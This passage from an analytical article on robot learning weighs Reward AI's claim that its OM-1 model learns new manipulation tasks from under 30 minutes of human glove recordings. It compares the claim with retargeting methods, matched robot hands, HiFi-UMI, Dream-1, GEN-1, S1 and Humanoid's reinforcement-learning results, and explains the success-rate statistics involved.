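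Pushing with 30 N at 0.5 m from the shoulder, at right angles to the arm, takes 15 newton-metres of torque. A desktop arm whose shoulder motor produces at most 10 newton-metres can push with only 20 N at that distance, and with less once it also has to hold up its own weight. A humanoid may be strong enough but lose its balance. To push horizontally with 30 N at a height of 1.2 m, a 50 kg robot has to keep its centre of mass about 7 cm in front of the point where its feet support it. Liu and colleagues' humanoid model also commands the feet, but OM-1's reported outputs don't include foot commands, so the controller would have to handle balance on its own.

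How fast an arm can move its hand depends on its posture as well as its motors. To move its hand outwards at 0.5 m/s, the small arm in the example has to turn its elbow at 173° per second at a distance of 500 mm, and at 525° per second at 590 mm, when the arm is almost straight. A controller can slow the movement to stay within the motors' limits, which is fine for lowering a glass. But if OM-1 has predicted that the fingers should open after 1.2 seconds and the robot moves at half speed, the gripper lets go when the glass is only halfway to the table. To prevent this, the controller would have to delay the release too, or OM-1 would have to update its prediction from the images and touch signals.

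**Touch sensors.** OM-1 learns from the glove's touch signals, but many robots have no touch sensors or a different kind. If the software fills in zeros for the missing readings, OM-1 receives the signal of a hand that hasn't touched anything, and may keep closing the gripper on a glass it already holds. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the touch signals out of some training examples, so the policy also learns to act from images alone. Converting every sensor's output to newtons makes the total force easier to compare, but a soft fingertip and a hard jaw still spread that force over different areas. The OSMO researchers avoided the problem by putting their glove on the robot's hand. Neither article identifies the sensors on Reward AI's robots.

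### Pinching a bolt and turning it

Suppose a person picks up a bolt between thumb and forefinger. The glove records a 6 mm gap between the two, a force of 5 N and the orientation of the hand. A two-finger gripper can copy this almost directly by lining up its jaws with the thumb and finger, closing them to 6 mm and pressing with 5 N.

The person then rolls the bolt between thumb and finger to screw it in. If the thumb slides 10 mm along the finger without slipping on the bolt, the bolt turns by

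sliding distance ÷ diameter = 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 radians

or about 95°. Meanwhile, the fingers stay 6 mm apart, the force stays near 5 N and the hand barely moves. In those signals, the person might as well be holding the bolt still. The cameras may show it turning, but OM-1's reported outputs include no command to slide one finger along the other, and a gripper with two rigid jaws couldn't do it anyway.

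The gripper could instead turn the bolt by rotating the whole wrist, letting go, rotating back and gripping again. Many robot wrists can turn further than a person's, so this might even be faster. But a policy trained to imitate people won't learn this method from someone who used only their fingers. Data collectors could ask people to turn the bolt from the wrist, which would make the recordings more useful for grippers but the work less natural.

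A robot hand with several jointed fingers might be able to copy the rolling movement. Software then has to convert the person's finger movements into joint angles for the robot, which roboticists call retargeting. A common approach is to look for the joint angles q that minimise

Σ ‖fᵢ(q) − xᵢ‖² + w ‖g(q) − d‖² + λ ‖q − q₀‖²

while keeping each joint within its limits. Here xᵢ is the position of the person's fingertip i, scaled to the size of the robot hand, and fᵢ(q) is where the robot's matching fingertip would be. The second part compares the gap between thumb and forefinger on the robot, g(q), with the person's gap, d. Each gap has a direction as well as a length. The last part discourages sudden jumps from the previous joint angles, q₀. The numbers w and λ set how much the gap and the jumps count.

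The gap needs its own term because small errors in position can ruin a grasp. Suppose the robot's thumb can't bend far enough and stops 4 mm outside its target. If only the fingertip positions count, the forefinger goes to its target, the gap is 4 mm too wide and the bolt falls. With w = 9, and ignoring jumps, the best solution moves the forefinger 3.6 mm towards the thumb. The grip is then off to one side, but the gap is only 0.4 mm too wide, which soft fingertips can make up for.

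Retargeting always finds the nearest possible motion, even when that motion is useless. For the two-finger gripper, q is a single number, the opening of the jaws. The best value stays at 6 mm while the bolt rolls, so the program keeps the gripper still. Developers therefore have to check the size of the remaining error or test the result in simulation.

### Building the robot hand to match the glove

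Some companies try to avoid retargeting by making the robot's hand as similar as possible to the demonstrator's. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) presents a model for controlling robots and a human-sized robot hand with 20 motor-driven degrees of freedom and soft material on its palm and fingers. The company also has a glove with touch sensors, and describes a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the human hand and the robot hand in The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026).

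The tasks in Genesis AI's videos require much more than pinching. The robot cracks an egg with one hand, screws a 1 cm cap onto a tube and shifts a pipette within its fingers to hang it up. It also solves a Rubik's Cube, following moves worked out by a separate program. Screwing on the cap and shifting the pipette are close to the kind of finger movement that a two-finger gripper can't copy.

However, according to Genesis AI's research post, these results come from GENE-26.5 running on another platform, not on the new hardware that the company says in its press release "exactly matches the human hand". Moving to the new hand is the next step, and there is still room to reduce the embodiment gap. The model also needs data from the robot, though less than an hour of it for most of the difficult skills. For skills that take under 20 seconds, that means fewer than 200 recordings.

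The company also replaced its arms' standard controller with its own. When the arm traced a circle 15 cm across in four seconds, the average error was about 20 mm with the supplier's controller and 2 mm with Genesis AI's. So even at a slow speed, about 12 cm/s, the same hand command can produce noticeably different paths on one arm, depending on the controller.

Origami Robotics, a five-person startup founded in 2026, has the same idea. Y Combinator's *Origami Robotics*, a profile that includes the company's launch post, describes a many-jointed hand and a recording glove that "match each other exactly". The founders say large gear systems make many robot hands hard to model, so they put the motors inside the joints. The profile says in one place that the design eliminates the embodiment gap and in another that it minimises it. The second claim is more plausible, but the company gives no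 success rates to support either. Origami has sold hands to other robotics laboratories.

A matched hand can go on different arms, because the controller handles the arm. But every robot that uses the recordings needs that hand, which makes this a narrower promise than Reward AI's. NVIDIA reports some evidence that skills can also carry over between different hands. Its EgoScale project first trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people. This stage improved the average success rate by 54% on a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and the benefit carried over to hands with fewer. Because EgoScale also used robot data, it is stronger evidence for sharing a model between hands than for training on human data alone.

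### Giving the person the robot's gripper

The reverse approach is to have people use a gripper like the robot's. With the handheld UMI gripper, a person can't roll a bolt between their fingers, so every demonstration uses a grasp the robot can copy. But the recordings depend on the hardware. *FastUMI* (2024) points out that UMI was closely tied to one model of gripper, and that moving it to another robot could involve redesigning mechanical parts, recalibrating sensors and changing the code.

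*HiFi-UMI*, which the company Simple AI published in July 2026, is the best test of whether such recordings can replace teleoperation. Its wearable gripper has one finger for the thumb and one for the other four fingers. The two-armed robot carries the same grippers and four wrist cameras, so the remaining embodiment gap is in the arms. The policies don't use the head cameras that track the person's hands.

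The researchers trained three models on each of four tasks, once with recordings from people and once with teleoperation data. For each combination of task and data, the robot made 40 attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task in time, the result stayed stable for two seconds and nobody had to intervene for safety. One person started the policy while another set out the objects, which limited the chance of favouring one policy.

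The results for two of the models were:

| Task | π0.5, people | π0.5, teleoperation | LingBot-VA, people | LingBot-VA, teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe up a stain with a towel | 65.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Fold a shirt | 77.5% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Put a remote control into a storage box | 85.0% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Sort a vegetable and a fruit onto plates | 82.5% | 75.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
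| All four tasks | 77.5% | 74.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The third model, StarVLA-QwenPI, succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with human recordings and 53.8% with teleoperation. With 160 attempts per policy, each of these comparisons has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the results rule out a large disadvantage for human recordings but not a moderate one.

The two sets of training data also differed in size and variety. For each task, there were 3,200 recordings from people (10 to 20 hours) and about 300 from teleoperation (3 to 7 hours). The researchers chose these amounts because recording people is much faster. The teleoperation data was collected in the test room, while the human recordings were all made elsewhere. The experiment therefore compares two practical ways of collecting data, and a single human recording may still be less useful for training than a teleoperated one.

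StarVLA-QwenPI is the most relevant model for Reward AI's claim because it was the only one of the three not already trained for robot control before the experiment. It started from a general model for images and text, with an untrained part for actions, so it reached its 51.3% success rate without any robot demonstrations. After additional training on 4,000 hours of other recordings from people, its success rate rose to 69.4%, still without robot demonstrations.

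In another test, the researchers gave LingBot-VA the true upcoming video and measured how well it predicted the hand's movements. The version trained on human recordings had an error of 21.1 mm on new human recordings and 24.3 mm on robot recordings. The difference of about 3 mm suggests that identical grippers and cameras make the two kinds of recording very similar as input to a model. The recordings still differed when the hand was empty, because the teleoperated gripper stayed fully open while people let theirs rest at whatever angle was comfortable.

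All of this happened on one type of robot. *HiFi-UMI* shows that a model can learn from people and control a robot with the same gripper, but the researchers say they haven't tested other robots, such as one with different arms, or tasks beyond the tabletop. They also describe RDT2, which trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from a redesigned UMI gripper. RDT2 did simple tasks on unfamiliar robots without robot data, but its developers added robot data when they needed reliable performance on a particular arm.

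### Training on many robots

Another remedy is to train one model on many different bodies so that it handles a new one better. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots that weren't in the training data. The task was walking, which doesn't need the precise finger contact that turning a bolt does, but the method could also help a control layer that has to work on many machines.

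Dream Labs has made the boldest published claim for robots that handle objects. Its Dream-1, which appeared in October 2026, is a world action model, meaning that it predicts both the robot's actions and how the scene will change on video. Its forerunner, DreamZero, still needed some data from each new robot. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that 30 minutes of this data were enough for DreamZero to adapt to a new body and still attempt tasks it hadn't trained on. Reward AI's figure refers to recordings of a person doing a new task, not data from a new robot.

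Dream Labs says Dream-1 doesn't even need that. Its page shows the model controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. All of them have two arms with two-finger grippers. The tasks include hanging a mug on a hook, putting an egg in a carton, folding a shirt and putting a straw into the neck of a bottle. Outside testers also ran it at about a dozen sites, where robots stacked cups and lifted a test tube from a rack. Dream Labs selected the simulation clips, up to five per robot, so they show what the model can do at its best.

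Dream-1 scored an average of 59% per task attempt in Dream Labs' own evaluation, according to 吕倩 (2026) in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. 吕倩 cautions that a benchmark score is different from a success rate in a real home or factory, and that it doesn't show the model can work unattended for long periods.

Dream-1 works across robots for much the same reason that Reward AI gives for OM-1. As 吕倩 explains, it outputs where each gripper should go and how far it should open, and leaves the joint commands to the robot. It uses a standard set of three cameras, one at the head and one at each wrist. Because the models are similar in this way, Dream-1's stated limits are a useful guide to where OM-1 might have trouble. Dream-1 doesn't cover walking, hands with many joints or control of the whole body. It also doesn't plan the path of the entire arm,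 so it can fail when there is an obstacle, a joint reaches its limit or the robot's arms move very differently from those it trained on. For such cases, Dream Labs offers to adapt the model using a few demonstrations from the customer.

Reward AI makes a broader claim, that its model works on robots including humanoids and industrial arms without adjustment for each machine. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since many humanoids have two-finger grippers and can do tabletop work without walking. If Reward AI tested only robots of that kind, its result would be similar to Dream Labs'. Controlling a robot hand that turns a bolt between its fingers would be a much harder test.

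## How much demonstration a new task needs

Reward AI says OM-1 learns a new task from less than 30 minutes of recordings, even when the task involves contact or a long sequence of movements. Darth Sahara and Дорошенко both attribute the figure to the company and add that OM-1 learns directly from people, without teleoperation or earlier training on the robot. As worded, the 30 minutes cover only the recordings of the new task. Training the model and resetting the objects between recordings take extra time.

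Half an hour is enough for 90 demonstrations of a 20-second task, such as putting a plug into a socket, or six of a five-minute task, such as folding a small pile of laundry. If the person needs ten seconds to reset the plug each time, the 90 demonstrations take 45 minutes.

Long tasks get much thinner coverage. A five-minute task might have 15 steps of 20 seconds each, so the recordings still contain 90 steps, but each step appears only six times. If the object can start anywhere on a table 60 cm square, neighbouring starting positions are about 6 cm apart with 90 evenly spread demonstrations and about 24 cm apart with six. The policy has to fill those wider gaps with what it learned from other tasks.

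A task can also be defined narrowly or broadly, and folding one familiar shirt on one table is much easier than folding any shirt. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) used about 131 hours of demonstrations, more than 260 times Reward AI's figure, collected on eight two-armed robot setups. Its robot then folded a random T-shirt successfully 90% of the time. Reward AI's video also shows robots folding clothes, but the articles don't report how much the clothes varied or how often the robots succeeded, so it is unclear how much of the difference in demonstration time comes from a better method and how much from an easier task.

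### What the model learned beforehand

Neither article describes OM-1's training before the half hour of demonstration for a new task. That half hour could be nearly all of the model's training data, or it could follow thousands of hours of other recordings. The second is more likely for a model that is supposed to handle many tasks.

Generalist has measured how much earlier training can matter. Its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, needs about an hour of robot data for each new task, after training on more than half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices. The company compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had skipped the earlier training:

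| Task | GEN-0 without earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Earlier training more than tripled GEN-0's average success rate. The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also had reinforcement learning, guidance from people and new techniques for running the model. Generalist doesn't say whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice. It says some other tasks haven't reached 99%.

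In that hour, GEN-1 has to adapt to the robot's body as well as learn the task, because the earlier recordings contain no robot data. Reward AI says its separate controller handles the robot's body, which would leave OM-1 only the task to learn. If that works, a figure below Generalist's isn't implausible. The amount of data needed also depends on the model, since in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data.

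### Learning from one video

Half an hour of demonstration is a long time by the standards of some recent systems. In August 2026 Skild AI, a US robotics company, released S1, a model that attempts a new task after receiving a single video of a person doing it. According to NVIDIA, S1 takes the video as an input, without any retraining. This is called in-context learning. A chatbot does something similar when it follows the format of an example a user pastes in, without any change to the numbers inside its network.

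The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会* that S1 succeeded on 66% of unseen tasks, compared with 9% for a model given only a written instruction. Demonstrations in the company's videos include making pancakes, brewing coffee and repotting a plant, and some tasks last more than ten minutes. Matching the result by ordinary retraining would take roughly 380 demonstrations. These would total about two hours if each lasted 20 seconds, or 63 hours if each lasted ten minutes.

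One video can replace so many demonstrations because a demonstration shows both which task the person wants and how to move. Skild AI points out that "hand me the mug" needs no demonstration, whereas nobody learns to fold a fitted sheet from a sentence. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) makes a similar point about putting away groceries. A demonstration shows where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, which the instruction leaves out. If a model can already grasp, pour and place, one video may be enough to show it what to do with those skills. Learning a movement that wasn't in its earlier training, such as releasing an unfamiliar kind of latch, is likely to take more.

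OM-1's recordings may have to do both jobs, since the articles list no written or spoken instructions among its inputs. Paxton's ideal example also uses the same hardware as the robot. A person's hand differs from the robot's, so some of what it demonstrates may not apply to the robot.

S1's skills depend on a large amount of earlier data. According to The Rundown AI, the comparison involved 100,000 hours of earlier training, and nobody has measured how much time or money the method saves when a company deploys a robot. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) lists the data sources as videos of people, gloves, simulation and teleoperation, so S1 had already learned from robots before it saw the video. Generalist's GEN-1.5, which also appeared in August, uses 3 to 12 seconds of one demonstration. It averaged a 59% success rate on ten simple, short tasks, according to The Rundown AI.

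Some models need no demonstration of a new task. Vedder notes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model for images and text, can control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training. Its earlier training included first-person video and teleoperation data.

### Why the minutes don't form a ranking

| System | Data for the new task | Earlier training | Robot data | Reported success |
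|---|---|---|---|---|
| OM-1 | Under 30 minutes of recordings of people | Not described | None | Not given |
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour on the robot | Over 500,000 hours from wearable devices | About 1 hour per task | 99% on average over three tasks |
| S1 | One video of a person | 100,000 hours from several sources | Some, in earlier training | 66% on unseen tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | General data, including video and teleoperation | Some, in earlier training | Basic tasks, no rate given |

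GPT-6 Astra ranks first by the table's second column and GEN-1 last, but GEN-1 has by far the highest success rate. The minutes also measure different things. Reward AI counts recordings of a person's hands, Generalist counts data from a robot, and S1 takes its video as input each time it does the task.

Whether to count earlier training depends on what the figure is for. A bakery that wants a robot to box cakes cares about the extra recordings it has to make, since the developer has already done the earlier training. Someone comparing training methods should count both. The earlier training per task falls as the number of tasks rises, so half a million hours comes to 500 hours per task over 1,000 tasks and half an hour per task over a million.

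The required success rate matters just as much. Going from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine out of ten failures, and those failures tend to come from rare situations that a short set of recordings is unlikely to contain. A system that reaches 60% after half an hour of recordings may need many more hours to reach 95%. Even with 10 to 20 hours of human recordings per task, the *HiFi-UMI* policies averaged only 51% to 78%. The most informative result for OM-1 would be its success rate after 5, 10, 20 and 30 minutes of recordings.

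### What 18 successes out of 20 can show

Suppose Reward AI reported that OM-1 had put in the plug in 18 of 20 attempts. The observed success rate would be 90%, but the true rate, meaning the one that would emerge over thousands of attempts, could be quite different. A common method for finding the plausible range keeps every true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

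where n is the number of attempts and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With n = 20, the plausible rates run from about 70% to 97%. At the lower end the robot fails almost one time in three, and at the upper end one time in 33. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%.

If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Generalist shows GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row without anyone stepping in. If every box came out right, the failure rate under those conditions was probably below 1.5%. The same rule would put the limit at about 0.17% for the 1,800 blocks it packed in a row and about 3.5% for the 86 T-shirts it folded in a row. These runs are unusually long for robot demonstrations and are much better evidence than a short video. However, the rule assumes that the company didn't pick its best run from many, and the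 result applies only to the objects and conditions in the run.

Long sequences need separate attention because Reward AI explicitly includes them in its claim. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the robot completes the task only 60% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time. Errors that carry over from one step to the next can make things worse. Retries help a great deal, though. If the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 97.5%. A report on a long task should therefore give the success rate for the complete task and for each step, and explain how many retries the robot had.

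It should also define success. A test that counts a partly inserted plug as a success will give a higher success rate than one that requires the lamp to light up. The time limit, where the objects start and whether a person may help also affect the rate. An attempt that someone stopped because the arm was about to hit the table has to count as a failure.

Conditions can even change during the test. In one training run at Humanoid, the robot's average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The company had used a frozen copy of the starting policy for around 10% of the attempts, and that copy's reward rose just as much, so training had achieved nothing and the conditions must have become easier. A company that tests a policy from 30 minutes of recordings on Monday and one from an hour of recordings on Friday could likewise mistake a change in conditions for the effect of the extra recordings.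 Alternating between the two policies on the same day avoids this.

### New objects, new rooms and more speed

The 90 demonstrations could show the same plug 90 times or 90 different plugs once each. Repeating one plug should produce a higher success rate with that plug, while varying the plugs should produce a more useful robot. Because the glove is portable, a person could also record ten demonstrations in each of nine rooms, which would be laborious with a teleoperated robot. The articles don't mention whether Reward AI tested OM-1 with objects or in rooms that weren't in the recordings.

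Humanoid tested how much practice with one kind of object improves a robot's handling of others. The robot took items from a cluttered container and handed them to a person. After it practised by reinforcement learning with water bottles only, its successful bottle picks per hour rose by 85%. The rate rose by 40% for snack cans, which have a similar shape, but by only 13% for small soft bags, partly because the robot was already good at picking them up and partly because bags need a different kind of grasp. All three kinds of object had appeared in the earlier demonstrations, so the test did not measure how the robot handles something completely new.

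Simulation may reduce the work of testing in many rooms. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a system that turns real robots, objects and surroundings into simulated ones. The company says performance in these simulations predicts which policies do better on real robots and where they fail. A simulated test could show that a policy has trouble when the socket is near the edge of the table, but the developers would still need attempts on a real robot to measure how often it succeeds.

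A test can also differ from the demonstrations in speed. People wearing a glove move at their normal pace, so OM-1 gets faster examples to copy than it would from teleoperation. But a robot that can't keep up may mistime its movements, like the gripper in the earlier example that let go of the glass halfway to the table.

Humanoid had a similar problem when it sped up a policy by 25%. The average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 because the arm pulled back before the gripper had closed. The reward recovered after more practice at that speed, and the company then repeated the process at 1.5 times the original speed. Going straight to 1.5 times would have lowered the reward too far for practice to restore it reliably.

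GEN-1 also became faster than its demonstrations by learning from experience. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each take about 34 seconds to fold an identical box. These times cover only the folding. Finished boxes per hour is a more useful measure for a factory because it includes pauses, retries and failures.

### Whether demonstrations are enough

Humanoid doesn't think demonstrations alone, however many, can make robots reliable enough for factories. Copying people doesn't teach a policy how serious a failure is, and the policy inherits their speed and quality of work. The company's alternative, KinetIQ Ascend, starts with a policy trained on teleoperation data and then has the robot practise the task on real hardware. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a penalty for easily detected mistakes, such as closing the gripper on nothing.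 A reward that comes sooner counts for more, which encourages speed. If the force at the wrist becomes too high, the attempt ends and the arm quickly retraces its last movements.

The company reports these results:

| Task | Practice | Success before | Success after | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% | 98% | +85% |
| Lift a large container with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | From 122 to 279 |
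| Move steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | From 291 to 412 |

The first two results are a large improvement. A robot that tries to lift 280 containers an hour and succeeds 77.6% of the time fails about 63 times an hour, enough to keep a human helper busy. At 98.9% it fails about three times an hour. At Humanoid's target of 99.9% it would fail about once every three and a half hours, and confirming that rate would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The robot did less well with the steel rings, where a third of the grasps still failed after five days. Output rose mainly because the robot moved faster and could try again.

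Humanoid compares each policy before and after practice, but doesn't report what several more days of demonstrations would have achieved. Its results therefore show that practice works, without showing whether more demonstrations would also have helped. Hugging Face reports a 90% success rate for folding shirts, which is higher than either of Humanoid's starting rates for a complete task, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

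Other companies are nevertheless turning to reinforcement learning too. Physical Intelligence uses it to improve on its imitation-trained base model. Skild AI writes that models like S1 are "capped at human capability" because they learned from human data, and it plans to follow demonstrations with reinforcement learning. It has shown a robot policy learning football in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself. People almost never fail to put in a plug, so a cap at human ability would hardly matter for a robot doing that task. But policies trained on human demonstrations usually perform well below human level.

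Vedder agrees that practice has to follow imitation, arguing from the history of language models. Those models first learned to imitate huge amounts of text, then smaller amounts of carefully chosen text. They still gave wrong answers confidently, because a confident guess often resembles the right answer more than an admission of doubt does. Developers improved this by having the models attempt whole problems and scoring the final answers. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path, and thinks having people correct a robot by hand on every new task until it is reliable is unworkable.

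Vedder and Humanoid disagree about where the practice should take place. Vedder is highly confident in simulation. Developers would simulate a real setting, let the policy practise there, and then put the policy on the real robot. Simulated practice is easy to scale up and doesn't damage robots. World Labs provides some support, reporting that policies trained entirely in its simulations worked on various real robots and tasks.

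Humanoid prefers real robots because it is still hard to accurately simulate grippers, objects and the contact between them for many different tasks. It also wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites, where each supervisor intervention would count as a failure to avoid. The company uses simulation to develop its methods, and its policies there routinely reach 100%. On the task for which it published both curves, the real robot improved at a similar rate to the simulated one over the period tested. Humanoid takes this as a sign that more practice will bring the real robot to 100% too, but small differences in friction or wear are most likely to matter in the last few percent.

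A language model that practises on maths problems will later face the same kind of problem, but a robot that practises in simulation may face different conditions in the real world. Vedder's comparison is therefore weakest for the contact tasks that Reward AI includes in its claim.

Humanoid argues that if a robot became reliable through practice, demonstrations would need to show only the right general ways of doing the task, and the robot could work out the details. Half an hour of glove recordings might well be enough for that. But as far as the articles show, only Reward AI's controller practises. Unless OM-1 does too, its reliability has to come entirely from the half hour of recordings and whatever it learned earlier.
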